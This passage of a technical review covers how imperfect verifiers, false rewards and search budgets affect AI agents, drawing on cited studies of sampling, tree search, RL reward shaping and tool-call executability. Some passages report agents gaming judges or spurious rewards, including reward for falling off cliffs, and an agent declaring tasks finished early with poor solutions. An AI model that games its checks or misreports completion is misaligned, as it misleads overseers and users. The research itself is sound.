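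cost per real success = (*n*/*s*) / (*p*/*s*)^*n*.

With a perfect verifier, *f* is 0 and the cost is *n*/*p*.

If there are five subgoals, *p* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.2, then *s* = 0.6. A run takes 8.3 attempts, compared with 10 with a perfect verifier. But only 40 percent of runs really complete the task, so each real success takes 20.7 attempts instead of 10. With ten subgoals, it takes 103 instead of 20.

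The ratio between the two costs is (*s*/*p*)^(*n*−1). With a single subgoal the ratio is 1, so false acceptance adds no cost, because the final check catches the error at once and the agent tries again. Each further subgoal multiplies the ratio by *s*/*p*, which is 1.2 in this example. All of the added cost comes from work the agent discards because of an error elsewhere in the chain.

The same verifier also harms a weak agent more than a strong one, because *s*/*p* equals 1 + *f*(1 − *p*)/*p*. With five subgoals and *f* = 0.2, an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of its attempts needs a search budget 9 percent larger than it would with a perfect verifier, while an agent that succeeds on 20 percent needs one 10.5 times as large.

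According to these formulas, a perfect check that adds *c* to the cost of every attempt is worthwhile as long as *c* is below (*s*/*p*)^(*n*−1) − 1. In the example with five subgoals this limit is about 1.07, so checking an attempt could cost slightly more than making it. The limit is only 0.2 with two subgoals and about 4.2 with ten. A developer could also keep the imperfect verifier and run the perfect check only on attempts that it accepts. With five subgoals, each perfect check could then cost up to 1.79, because only 60 percent of attempts would need one.

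A verifier can also be too strict. Suppose it never accepts a failure but rejects half of the real successes. A two-step task then takes 8 attempts, compared with 4.8 under the lenient verifier. On a five-step task, the strict verifier needs slightly fewer attempts, 20 compared with 20.7. Strictness can reduce the number of attempts on long chains because an early false acceptance can waste a lot of later work.

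### What happens after the error comes to light

All these numbers are derived, and they depend heavily on the assumption that a single error sends the agent back to the start. The table shows the cost per real success under other assumptions, again with *p* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.2.

| What happens when the final check finds an error | 5 subgoals | 10 subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing to find, because the verifier is perfect | 10 | 20 |
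| The agent redoes only the failed subgoals | 10 | 20 |
| The agent goes back to the first failed subgoal and redoes everything after it | 13.3 | 35 |
| The agent starts again | 20.7 | 103 |
| The agent starts again, and no subgoal after a failed one can truly succeed | 32.4 | 206 |

False acceptance adds no attempts if the subgoals are independent and the final check identifies the failed ones. Each subgoal takes 1/*p* attempts on average, whether the verifier detects a failure immediately or the final check detects it later. Updating five unrelated customer records roughly fits this case.

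If a failed step invalidates later work but not earlier work, the cost is *n*/*p* + (*s* − *p*)*n*(*n* − 1)/(2*ps*). This grows with the square of the number of subgoals, rather than exponentially as it does when the agent has to start again. Saving the environment state after each subgoal, where possible, therefore partly substitutes for a better verifier.

The last row describes a chain in which each step needs the one before it. Once a cancellation has failed, for example, the refund that depends on it can't succeed, so the verifier can accept later attempts only by mistake. Each later subgoal then takes 1/*f* = 5 attempts on average instead of 1.67. The average run takes 13 attempts, compared with 10 for a perfect verifier, so here the false acceptance doesn't save any budget. Real agents would probably do better than this, because a string of errors may prompt them to recheck the cancellation.

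The model treats *p* as the same for every attempt, but an agent that misread the fare rules will probably misread them again after a restart. The model also assumes that the agent can always restart, which isn't possible after some actions, such as a payment to the wrong card. There may also be no final check, and then the customer bears the consequences of the error, which the search budget doesn't include.

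The right value of *f* is also unclear. *Gaming the Judge* found rates of about 6 percent for o4-mini and 29 percent for GPT-4o before any rewriting. With *p* = 0.5 and five subgoals, these rates would multiply the cost per real success by about 1.3 and 2.8. But they are rates for whole runs, and a judge may do better or worse on single steps.

### The ceiling on repeated attempts

Many systems have the agent make several separate attempts at the whole task and submit one that the verifier accepts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance that the submitted attempt is correct. Let *a* be the probability that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and let *s* be the probability that the verifier accepts it at all. The first acceptance comes at attempt *k* and is correct with probability (1 − *s*)^(*k*−1) × *a*. Adding this up over *N* attempts gives

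success after *N* attempts = (*a*/*s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

The first factor, *a*/*s*, is the verifier's precision, the share of accepted attempts that are correct. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of *N* attempts, which approaches 1 as *N* grows. More attempts raise only the second factor, so the chance of success can't exceed *a*/*s*. In the chain model, *p*/*s* is the same limit for a single subgoal, and it applies to each of the chain's *n* subgoals.

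For example, suppose an agent gets a task right 10 percent of the time, and the verifier accepts every correct attempt and 20 percent of wrong ones. Then *s* is 0.28, and the ceiling on the chance of submitting a correct attempt is 36 percent. After ten attempts, the agent has a 65 percent chance of having produced at least one correct attempt, but only a 34 percent chance of submitting one. Further attempts bring the chance of having produced one close to 100 percent without raising the ceiling.

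The formula assumes that attempts on a given task are independent and that the verifier's error rates stay fixed. Iyengar lets these rates differ between tasks and averages over them. The gap also appears in measured data. When Llama-3-8B answered each of a set of competition mathematics problems many times, at least one answer was right for 98 percent of the problems, but a majority vote chose the right answer for about 43 percent.

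*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) argues that there is a ceiling on what repeated attempts can achieve. The researchers had models write short Python programs, kept those that passed a benchmark's original tests, and ran a much more thorough set of tests on them. Among the programs they kept, those from weaker models failed the thorough tests more often. If a weak model's passing programs are correct less often than a strong model's first attempts, the weak model can't catch up by trying again, however large its budget. The researchers found many such pairs of models.

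A later result from Iyengar seems to conflict with this, but both can hold because they measure different rates. Stroebl and colleagues measure how many accepted programs are wrong, while Iyengar, who presents the work as a replication, measures how many wrong programs the tests accept. Iyengar found that the original tests accepted only 1.5 percent of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31 percent of those by GPT-4o. If a model is right 10 percent of the time and the tests accept 1.5 percent of its errors, about 12 percent of its accepted programs are wrong. If another model is right 85 percent of the time and the tests accept 31 percent of its errors, only about 5 percent of its accepted programs are wrong. A better model can therefore be more reliable overall and still make errors that are harder to catch, so a developer who changes the model should measure the verifier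 again.

### Why the best number of attempts can be small

Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a penalty for submitting a wrong program, to represent harms such as the damage from a hidden bug. When that penalty was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they tested, even though the attempts carried no penalty. If the penalty for a wrong program is high enough, it is best to make no attempts. The result was less clear-cut at low penalties, where the Code Llama models could benefit from many more attempts than Llama-3.1-70B.

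The ceiling formula alone doesn't explain why the limit on attempts can be small but non-zero. On a single task with known rates, an accepted answer has either a positive average value, so further attempts always help, or a negative one, so even one attempt is too many. The limit comes from mixing tasks of different difficulty. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with a 50 percent chance of success per attempt, and half are nearly impossible, with a 1 percent chance. The verifier accepts 5 percent of wrong answers, and each accepted wrong answer subtracts four times the reward that a correct one adds. The first attempt then adds 0.106 to the average reward, the second adds 0.007, and the third subtracts 0.038. After two attempts the agent has solved most of the easy tasks, so most of the remaining tasks are nearly impossible ones, on which an accepted answer is usually wrong.

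In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) grouped mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needed before a verifier had accepted one answer and rejected another. Experts then judged a sample of the accepted answers and found that 28 percent were false acceptances on problems that needed two attempts, 35 percent on those that needed three or four, and 49 percent on those that needed five to eight.

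Repeated failure is evidence that the model can't solve the problem, so an eventual acceptance is more likely to be the verifier's mistake, even though the verifier hasn't become more lenient. Under Rao and colleagues' definitions, if a verifier accepts a share *ε* of wrong answers and one in *N* of all answers, then a share (*N* − 1)*ε*/(1 − *ε*) of its acceptances is false. With *ε* = 5 percent, 5 percent of acceptances are false when the verifier accepts one answer in two, and 37 percent when it accepts one in eight.

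The human figures start much higher than this example, perhaps because the researchers are also concerned with correct answers that rest on faulty reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model used to judge the same samples, classified only 7 to 13 percent of the acceptances as false. A developer who relied on it would have underestimated the rate of false acceptances by a factor of about four.

Late acceptances may also make poor training data. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 21.7 on five mathematics benchmarks after training on answers found within two attempts per problem. Allowing 16 attempts gave it about three times as many training examples but a lower average of 20.7. The drop is small, and false acceptances may not be the only cause, since Rao and colleagues also show that a model must change more to learn from answers it rarely produces.

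### Asking the verifier again

Taking a majority vote among several judges raises the ceiling if their mistakes are independent, but judges often accept the same wrong answers. Iyengar proves that voting lowers the ceiling exactly when it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones.

With real judges, majority voting hardly helped on one set of problems and helped on another. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, a randomly chosen judge accepted 50.7 percent of wrong answers and 93.1 percent of correct ones. A majority vote of nine calls accepted 53.4 percent of wrong answers and 95.5 percent of correct ones. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so voting mostly repeated shared mistakes and hardly changed the share of problems on which the system submitted a correct answer. On GPQA, a set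 of difficult science questions, a vote of nine calls reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. With 64 candidate answers per question, this raised success by 4.8 percentage points.

Stricter judging can lower the success rate when the agent has few attempts. Iyengar also studied a coding agent that fixed real software issues while a language model judged its patches. The agent resolved 32.5 percent of issues in a single attempt. Submitting only patches that the judge gave a probability of at least 0.5 reduced this to 25.1 percent, because the judge rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt. The best threshold was lenient with two attempts and stricter with four or more.

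### When false acceptance helps

On a single task, a verifier that makes false acceptances can't do better than a perfect verifier that uses no budget. If the agent really completes a run in the chain model, the verifier made no false acceptance in that run, so a perfect verifier would have made the same decisions and used the same budget. A false "done" saves budget, but this is useful only if the budget goes to something else.

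This can happen when one budget covers many tasks. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, compare two ways to spend such a budget. In solve-to-completion, the model works on one problem until the verifier accepts an answer, then starts the next. In their own method, Reset-and-Discard, the model attempts each problem once, drops those with an accepted answer, and repeats this with the rest.

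The researchers recorded many answers from a small Llama model to 1,319 school mathematics problems and simulated verifiers with different error rates. The table shows the percentage of problems the model correctly solved when the budget averaged one or three attempts per problem.

| False acceptance / false rejection | Solve-to-completion, 1 attempt | Solve-to-completion, 3 attempts | Reset-and-Discard, 1 attempt | Reset-and-Discard, 3 attempts |
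|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% / 0% | 33.6 | 98.3 | 81.3 | 99.0 |
| 2% / 10% | 41.5 | 97.3 | 73.2 | 97.3 |
| 8% / 15% | 52.1 | 94.4 | 69.2 | 94.4 |
| 25% / 5% | 67.5 | 90.3 | 77.3 | 90.3 |

With the smaller budget, a verifier that wrongly accepted a quarter of failures doubled the number of problems that solve-to-completion actually solved, because the model moved on from problems that would otherwise have used much of the budget. With the larger budget, the false acceptances did harm because the model never returned to a problem wrongly marked as solved. On a set of programming problems, verifier errors still helped even with five attempts per problem. Solve-to-completion solved 39.8 percent with a perfect verifier and 83.9 percent with one that made each kind of error 5 percent of the time.

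The effect can be large. Suppose an agent has an endless supply of tasks, half with a 50 percent chance of success per attempt and half with a 1 percent chance. If it persists with each task until it succeeds, it needs 51 attempts on average per real success. If the verifier accepts 20 percent of failures, the average falls to 7.3 attempts, but 56 percent of the accepted tasks are false successes. If the verifier is perfect and the agent leaves each task after one attempt, the average is 3.9 attempts and there are no false successes.

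False acceptance helps here only because it accidentally makes the search give up on some problems, and a deliberate rule for giving up works better. Meir and colleagues prove that trying the problems with the fewest failures first gives the most real successes per attempt of any strategy built on independent attempts. This holds for any verifier whose false-acceptance and false-rejection rates add up to less than 1. In a test on real software issues with a coding agent and a perfect verifier, Reset-and-Discard solved as many issues as solve-to-completion with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts.

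The method needs tasks that the agent can leave and come back to. It can't help within a chain of dependent steps. For example, an agent that gives up on cancelling a booking can't move on to the refund, so it has to abandon the task or report that it is stuck.

Stopping at the first accepted answer can also save budget when the verifier is fairly accurate, because further attempts don't make that answer any more likely to be right. Iyengar simulated this using measured error rates for competitive programming problems and found that it used 5 to 25 percent less budget for about the same success rate. Using the saved budget on unsolved problems raised the success rate by 0.56 percentage points on average. The gain was small because most of the unsolved problems were too hard for any of the models.

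### Overestimated branches in tree search

When a tree search such as LATS wrongly scores a branch as successful, it keeps returning to that branch. Suppose one branch assumes a refund that never happened and has an average score of 0.8, while a sound branch has an accurate average of 0.5. With the standard bonus for rarely visited branches, the false branch gets about two-thirds of the first 20 visits and about 92 percent of the first 1,000.

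These figures assume that the false branch keeps its high score. If the scorer makes a single mistake and later visits return accurate scores, the branch's average falls. One false score of 1 followed by nine accurate zeros gives an average of 0.1, so the search wastes some visits but recovers. If the scorer makes the same mistake in every state that follows the failed refund, the average stays high and the search keeps favoring that branch.

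An underestimated branch is harder to recover from, because the search seldom returns to it to correct the estimate. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) uses this to build a worst case for UCT, the selection rule LATS uses. At each of *D* levels, the search can leave the main path for a partial reward or continue along it. The partial reward is smaller the further along the path the search leaves it, and only the end of the path gives the full reward of 1. Since each side branch looks better than the path beyond it, UCT visits side branches an enormous number of times before it reaches the end.

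Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, correct an error in the original proof and extend it to the search used in AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at Go. For a variant of UCT that explores more than the original, their formula gives a minimum of 2^65,536 visits at depth 40, compared with about 2^40, or a trillion, to try every path. Their examples appear to use natural logarithms where the formula requires base 2, which overstates the bound at the depths they choose, but the growth is just as extreme.

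This mathematical result shows that UCT can be very slow to leave a branch that looks good early. A false score can make a worthless branch look good, but the result doesn't measure how much extra searching that causes, because it concerns a tree designed to be difficult in which every reward is accurate. Language agents also search much smaller trees, often with a few dozen nodes, so they will run out of budget long before they reach such numbers. A more realistic danger is that they use most of a small budget on the wrong branch.

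Tree search can waste its budget for reasons other than false success, so waste alone doesn't show that false successes occurred. *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied searches for solutions to mathematics problems with small models. Monte Carlo tree search used 10,700 tokens per school-level problem and got 83.8 percent right. Generating several complete solutions and keeping the highest-scoring one used 830 tokens and got 81.9 percent right. Much of the extra token use came from exploring equivalent steps, such as "3+4=7" and "4+3=7". Scores also varied so much between equally correct solutions that the search kept switching paths without finishing them. Merging duplicate steps and reducing the variation in scores cut token use to 2,600 per problem and raised accuracy to 85.3 percent.

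### Learning from false rewards

A false reward during training has a more lasting effect than one during a search, because the agent learns to repeat whatever earned it. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, trained agents to play three games in which real rewards are rare: Montezuma's Revenge, the navigation puzzles in Minigrid, and the survival game Crafter. They added rewards from vision-language models, which scored how closely the agent's recent behaviour matched a written instruction. For comparison, they gave other agents an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, regardless of the instructions.

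The table shows the scores with one of the two instruction-based rewards that they tested. BiMI is their proposed remedy.

| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity to the instruction | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Similarity with BiMI, plus novelty | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

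In all three games, the agents did worse with the similarity reward than with no extra reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent had to fetch a key, it earned rewards even for falling off cliffs. The similarity scores also stayed high even when the researchers negated an instruction, reversed the agent's actions, or removed half of a two-part task.

To find out which errors matter, the researchers built an artificial reward based on perfect knowledge of the subgoals, then introduced errors in two ways. One version left out the reward for some subgoals. The other rewarded every subgoal correctly but also gave a small one-off reward of 0.1 at some useless locations. The false rewards did more harm than the missing ones. The comparison was controlled, but it doesn't establish how much worse a false reward is in general, because leaving out a given percentage of subgoals isn't obviously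 equivalent to placing false rewards on the same percentage of the map.

The theoretical explanation is that a false reward makes the agent appear closer to its goal than it is. Suppose a reward of 1 loses 1 percent of its value for each step the agent must still take. A state 100 steps from the goal is worth 0.37, but if a false reward makes it look only 50 steps away, it appears to be worth 0.61. The agent then has a reason to stay near that state. Huang and colleagues prove that missing rewards don't change a certain upper bound on the agent's loss, while false rewards raise it, which allows for a worse result but doesn't guarantee one.

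BiMI gives a reward for each instruction only once, and only if the similarity passes a high threshold. It reduces this reward by the frequency with which the instruction passed the threshold in the previous round of training. If "climb the ladder" passed in 30 percent of steps, its reward falls from 1 to 0.7. This discourages the agent from relying on a signal that triggers constantly.

The remedy tripled the score in Minigrid and slightly raised it in Montezuma's Revenge, but lowered it in Crafter. On its own, it never beat the novelty reward. Combining the two gave the best scores in Minigrid and Montezuma's Revenge, which suggests that cautious rewards work well if something else encourages the agent to explore. In Crafter, the agent scored higher without any version of the similarity reward. The researchers acknowledge that they chose games with unusually sparse rewards, which may exaggerate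 the harm from false rewards, and that credit for partly correct behaviour can help exploration. Their reward models are also far weaker than current ones, so the results are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size today.

### Budget that current agents waste or leave unused

Agents often keep using up their budget on tasks they will fail. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) recorded runs by five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, on puzzles, search questions, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. It then replayed each run, one step at a time, to the model that produced it. At each step the model had to estimate how much more budget it would need or declare the task impossible.

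All five models were too optimistic in all four settings. In failed runs, they still rated the task as feasible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. They mostly detected the failure only in the last fifth of the run. Stopping a run when the model rated the task as impossible would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

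That is usually a good trade if the aim is a low cost per real success. If half of all runs succeed and every run costs the same, these figures reduce that cost by about 6 percent in the least favourable combination and about 30 percent in the most favourable. The calculation leaves out the tokens needed to ask the model for its estimates. The waste in these runs comes from persistence, not from false reports of success, so a false "done" would have made them cheaper.

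In the same experiment, some runs can exhaust their budget while others stop too soon. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tested whether agents can turn a language model's abilities into cheaper programs. Of 60 runs, 21 used up their budget of 5 million tokens before the agent declared the task finished. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often marked the task complete early and delivered poor solutions with budget left. Some agents improved substantially without the limit, but this did not close the gap with the original models.

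*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) gives the clearest measurements of unused budget. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered difficult research questions with limits of 10, 30 or 100 calls to each of two tools, one for searching the web and one for opening pages. It averaged 13.8 searches per question with a limit of 30 and 14.2 with a limit of 100. At the higher limit, it left about 86 percent of its searches unused, although only 12.6 percent of its answers were correct.

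According to the paper, the agent stops either because it believes its answer is good enough or because it is stuck. Only the first is a hallucinated success, and the paper doesn't report how often each occurs. Showing the agent its remaining budget after every call raised accuracy from 12.6 to 14.6 percent at the highest limit, so part of the problem was that the agent didn't know how much budget it had left.

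A larger search budget can make each correct answer more expensive. Dividing the average cost per question by the accuracy gives about 50 cents per correct answer with a limit of 10 calls, 76 cents with 30 and 79 cents with 100. When Liu and colleagues limited the agent to 10 calls and showed it its remaining budget, it got 12.8 percent of the questions right at about 53 cents per correct answer. That matched the accuracy of the agent with the limit of 100 at about two-thirds of the cost.

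## What it means for a sequence of actions to be executable

The longer an agent builds on a failed step, the more of its search budget it wastes, so it helps to know which call failed first. The final result may not show this, because agents sometimes make an invalid call and still finish the task. Rezaeian and colleagues check a run's calls in order and record the first one the environment cannot execute.

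### Four conditions on every call

An action is executable if it meets four conditions in the state just before it runs. The table applies them to the airline example, assuming that the refund tool accepts only cancelled bookings.

| Condition | A refund call that breaks it |
|---|---|
| The tool is available | The agent calls "reverse_charge", a tool the airline does not have |
| The arguments are valid | The agent gives the amount as "full fare", but the tool requires a number |
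| The preconditions hold | The agent asks for the refund before it has cancelled the booking |
| The references exist | The agent names payment P-88, but the airline has no payment with that number |

The last of these errors is the hardest to spot in a transcript, because P-88 looks like a real payment number.

A *prefix* is the first *k* calls of a run. It is executable if every call in it runs in the state that the earlier calls produced. The checking program replays the calls from the starting state until the environment rejects one. A single invalid call makes every prefix that contains it non-executable, even if the agent later repairs the mistake. Any executable sequence gets full marks, whether or not it matches a reference solution.

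These conditions cover only what the environment can test. Cancelling a ticket against the airline's rules is still executable in τ-bench, and a call can run without error but not advance the task.

### Measuring where a run breaks

Let *T* be the number of calls in a run. The *first-error depth*, *F*, is the position of the first invalid call, or *T* + 1 if every call is valid. Suppose four airline runs go as follows.

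| Run | Calls (*T*) | First invalid call | *F* | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | None | 6 | Yes |
| B | 6 | Third | 3 | Yes |
| C | 4 | Second | 2 | No |
| D | 5 | None | 6 | No |

The *survival curve* gives the share of all runs that reach *k* calls without an invalid one:

*S*(*k*) = (number of runs with *F* > *k*) / (number of runs).

Here the curve is at 100 percent at one call, 75 percent at two, and 50 percent from three to five. It drops to zero at six because runs A and D ended after five calls, not because of a new error. To separate the effect of errors from that of runs ending, Rezaeian and colleagues write the curve as the share of runs that reach depth *k* multiplied by the share of those that are still executable. At five calls this is 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2.

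The *share of fully executable runs* is

*q* = (number of runs with *F* = *T* + 1) / (number of runs),

which is 50 percent in the example. The *recovery rate* is the success rate among the other runs:

*r* = (completed runs with *F* ≤ *T*) / (all runs with *F* ≤ *T*).

Runs B and C each contain an invalid call and only B succeeded, so this is also 50 percent.

A success after an invalid call doesn't prove that the agent repaired anything, because the task may never have needed that call. *SciAgentGym* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tool use, defines the recovery rate differently, as the chance that the next action after a mistake is correct. An agent could score well on that measure and still fail most of its tasks, so the two rates aren't comparable.

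### Two routes to success

Every run either contains an invalid call or doesn't, so the successes divide into the same two groups. If *s* is the success rate among fully executable runs, then those runs contribute *qs* to the overall success rate and the others contribute (1 − *q*)*r*. Adding them gives

final success = *qs* + (1 − *q*)*r*.

In the example, this is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5.

An agent can therefore have a high success rate with few fully executable runs, as long as it usually succeeds after its errors. If *s* and *r* stay the same, making more runs fully executable raises success only when *s* is greater than *r*, which is usually true but not guaranteed. In one of the experiments below, GPT-4.1 completed 14 of the 26 tasks in which it made an invalid call (54 percent) and about 45 percent of those in which it made none. With only 26 runs in the first group, chance could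 explain the difference, but the result is a reason not to assume that a run with an invalid call will fail.

### Agents that follow an unchecked plan

Rezaeian and colleagues applied these measures to 6,768 runs on three benchmarks. They took 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests sequences of calls over several turns of conversation, and 200 from ToolSandbox, which simulates tools that change a stored state, such as a contact list. They also used all 164 airline and retail tasks in the basic set of τ³-bench, a later version of Yao and colleagues' benchmark that corrects some of the original tasks.

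Three models, GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1 and Llama-4 Maverick, attempted every task once with each of four agent designs:

- **No plan:** the agent alternates between reasoning and calls, a design known as ReAct.
- **Optional plan:** the agent writes a plan first but doesn't have to follow it.
- **Unchecked plan:** the agent gets the plan as an instruction to follow.
- **Checked plan:** a language model looks for missing tools, bad arguments and unmet preconditions before the agent makes any call. It can send the plan back for revision, up to a limit of five versions.

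The table shows the results for GPT-5.4. Each cell gives the percentage of tasks completed, followed by the percentage of runs that were fully executable.

| Design | BFCL | ToolSandbox | τ³-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 61 / 69 | 59 / 74 | 43 / 95 |
| Optional plan | 78 / 78 | 61 / 82 | 46 / 94 |
| Unchecked plan | 94 / 47 | 69 / 48 | 51 / 93 |
| Checked plan | 94 / 94 | 63 / 94 | 46 / 93 |

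On BFCL, the agent with an unchecked plan completed as many tasks as the one with a checked plan, but only half as many of its runs were fully executable. The identity shows how both could reach 94 percent. Every fully executable run succeeded under both designs. Runs with an invalid call all failed with the checked plan, but 88 percent of them succeeded with the unchecked plan. A leaderboard that reports only final success would rank the two designs equal.

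Checking also made far more runs executable on ToolSandbox, and the increase held for all three models on both benchmarks. But it didn't consistently help agents complete their tasks. On ToolSandbox, GPT-5.4 completed 63 percent of tasks with a checked plan and 69 percent with an unchecked one, though this difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Whether agents recovered from an invalid call depended heavily on their design. On BFCL, agents with an unchecked plan succeeded in about 348 of the 426 runs in which they made an invalid call, across all three models, compared with about 2 of 473 for agents with the other three designs. This may be because unchecked plans cause errors that are easy to fix, such as making a call before looking up the number it needs. The plan may also give the agent a list of steps to return to after an error. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these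 explanations.

Rezaeian and colleagues also didn't isolate the value of checking, because their checked design adds revision and extra computation. They didn't compare that design with software that prevents a model from writing malformed arguments, which might remove some of the same errors with less computation.

Each result comes from a single run per task, and an agent's results can vary between runs. Kraishan (2026) found in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* that two runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3 percent of the time, even when no tool failed. The gap between 47 and 94 percent on 200 tasks is too large to dismiss as this kind of variation, but smaller differences in the table could be due to it.

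### Where checking the plan did not help

On τ³-bench, checking the plan did not help. GPT-5.4 had little room to improve, since only 9 to 12 of its 164 runs with each design contained an invalid call. This can't fully explain the result, because Llama-4 made invalid calls in 40 percent of its runs with an unchecked plan and 49 percent with a checked one.

Rezaeian and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis to test, that plans go out of date when a customer's replies change what the agent has to do, whereas BFCL tasks are more fixed in advance.

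They then ran a closer comparison on the same 164 tasks. GPT-5.4 started each task with the same initial plan in every condition, and only the checking differed. When GPT-5.4 also checked the plan, up to five times, the share of fully executable runs rose by 0.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.8 to +3.0. Final success didn't change, though the confidence interval of ±7.3 points is consistent with a moderate effect in either direction. The checks added about 40,700 tokens and 177 seconds per task, compared with the roughly 95,000 tokens and 68 seconds that agents with an unchecked plan had used in the main experiment.

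Two other conditions did worse than the unchecked plan. Final success fell by 8.5 points when GPT-4.1 checked the plan, and by 7.3 points when the software told the agent that its plan had been accepted, although nothing had checked it. Both intervals exclude zero, but GPT-4.1's only just does. Neither condition changed how many runs were fully executable. The false approval may have made the agent less likely to depart from a bad plan, but that is a guess.

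These results may not carry over to stronger agents. Sierra, which publishes the benchmark, reports that frontier models routinely complete more than 80 percent of its airline, retail and telecom tasks on the first attempt. GPT-5.4 completed 43 to 51 percent in this experiment, so something in the set-up seems to have lowered its success rate. Invalid calls were too rare to be the main cause.

### Llama-4's successes after an invalid call

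Llama-4 with an unchecked plan is the extreme case on BFCL. Its very first call was invalid in 47 percent of runs, and only 5 percent of runs got through four calls without an invalid one. Of its 200 runs, 10 were fully executable, and all 10 succeeded. Of the other 190, 138 succeeded. Final success was therefore

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.726 = 0.74.

If a developer gave no reward to any run that contains an invalid call, 138 of the 148 successes (93 percent) would earn no reward. For GPT-5.4 with an unchecked plan, about half of the successes would earn no reward. With a checked plan, all of both models' BFCL successes would still be rewarded, because neither model completed a task after an invalid call.

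The downside of such a rule thus depends on the agent and would change during training. The 93 percent figure comes from a fixed set of runs, so it doesn't show what an agent trained under the rule would learn. It suggests, though, that the rule is riskiest early in training, when invalid calls are common.

### Voiding a run or withholding credit for one call

A milder rule withholds credit only for the call that failed. Rezaeian and colleagues describe a run in which an agent has to delete a contact. The agent first passes the contact's phone number to the deletion tool, which requires an internal identifier. The tool rejects the call and nothing changes. The agent then searches by phone number, finds the identifier and deletes the contact.

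Under the voiding rule, this run gets a reward of 0, the same as if the contact were still there. Under the milder rule, it keeps the reward for finishing the task and gets separate credit for the search and the deletion, but none for the rejected call. An agent that searched first would still have a better record, because both of its calls would be valid, compared with two of the three here.

The difference affects which steps training reinforces. Many training methods compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce every step of an attempt if its reward is above the group's average. Suppose one attempt succeeds without an invalid call, two succeed after repairing one, and one fails. If the reward is 1 for final success and 0 otherwise, the average is 0.75, and training reinforces both repaired attempts. If any invalid call reduces the reward to 0, the average is 0.25, and training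 discourages every step of the repaired attempts, including the search that fixed the error, as much as it discourages the failed attempt.

Voiding can also leave the model with nothing to learn from, because when every attempt in a group earns the same reward, none is above average. If each attempt had Llama-4's 5 percent chance of being fully executable, about two-thirds of groups of eight would contain no rewarded attempt. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) addresses this problem by turning failed runs into practice in recovering from errors. Its method generates an explanation of the error, adds it to the failed run, and has the model try several continuations from there.

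*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examined training in which only the final answer determines credit. When a run ends with a wrong answer, its valid calls and successful retries receive the same negative credit as its mistakes. The paper proves that, within a group of right and wrong attempts, calls receive negative credit overall exactly when the wrong attempts contain more tool-call text per turn. This can happen even if most attempts are right. In one training run, the model kept using tools about as often, but a shrinking share of its calls worked. Voiding would probably make this worse by placing repaired runs, with all their retries, among the attempts that training discourages.

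### The case for some penalty

Ignoring failed calls altogether is also a problem, because models can keep making them. In *rStar2-Agent*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve mathematics problems by writing code. They rewarded only the final answer, so a successful run with failed calls received the same reward as one without. Errors in the successful runs fell at first, then levelled off at about 10 percent of calls for one model and 15 percent for another.

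A failed call can also make later steps harder, even if it changes nothing in the environment. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) paused agents partway through simulated household tasks and inserted one to three failed actions, with their error messages, into the record. The state of the house and the number of actions left stayed the same. One inserted failure lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points, and three lowered it by 8.2 to 8.8. Neutral text of the same length also lowered the success rate, so the errors themselves accounted for 1.9 to 3.8 points.

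This is good causal evidence for a small penalty. A failed call lowers the chance of success by less than five percentage points, which hardly justifies taking away the whole reward. The size of the effect may differ in other environments.

Wang and colleagues also tested a moderate penalty in training. They scored each run on final success and on

(calls that executed) / (all calls),

compared each score with the other attempts at the same task, and combined the two results. Compared with training on final success alone, this raised the success rate in all six combinations of model and task type that they tried. For Qwen3-8B on the household tasks, it rose from 31.2 to 41.2 percent. The success rate among runs with an error rose in five of the six combinations, and for Qwen3-8B on household tasks it went from 21.0 to 52.4 percent. Rewarding valid calls evidently doesn't have to come at the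 expense of recovery. The method still gives every step in a run the same credit, so it favours cleaner runs without singling out the faulty call.

Shang and colleagues feared that explicitly penalising errors would discourage exploration early in training, so they instead generated twice as many attempts as they needed and selected which to train on. They favoured successful attempts with fewer errors, and chose failed attempts at random to keep a variety of mistakes. Errors in successful attempts then kept falling.

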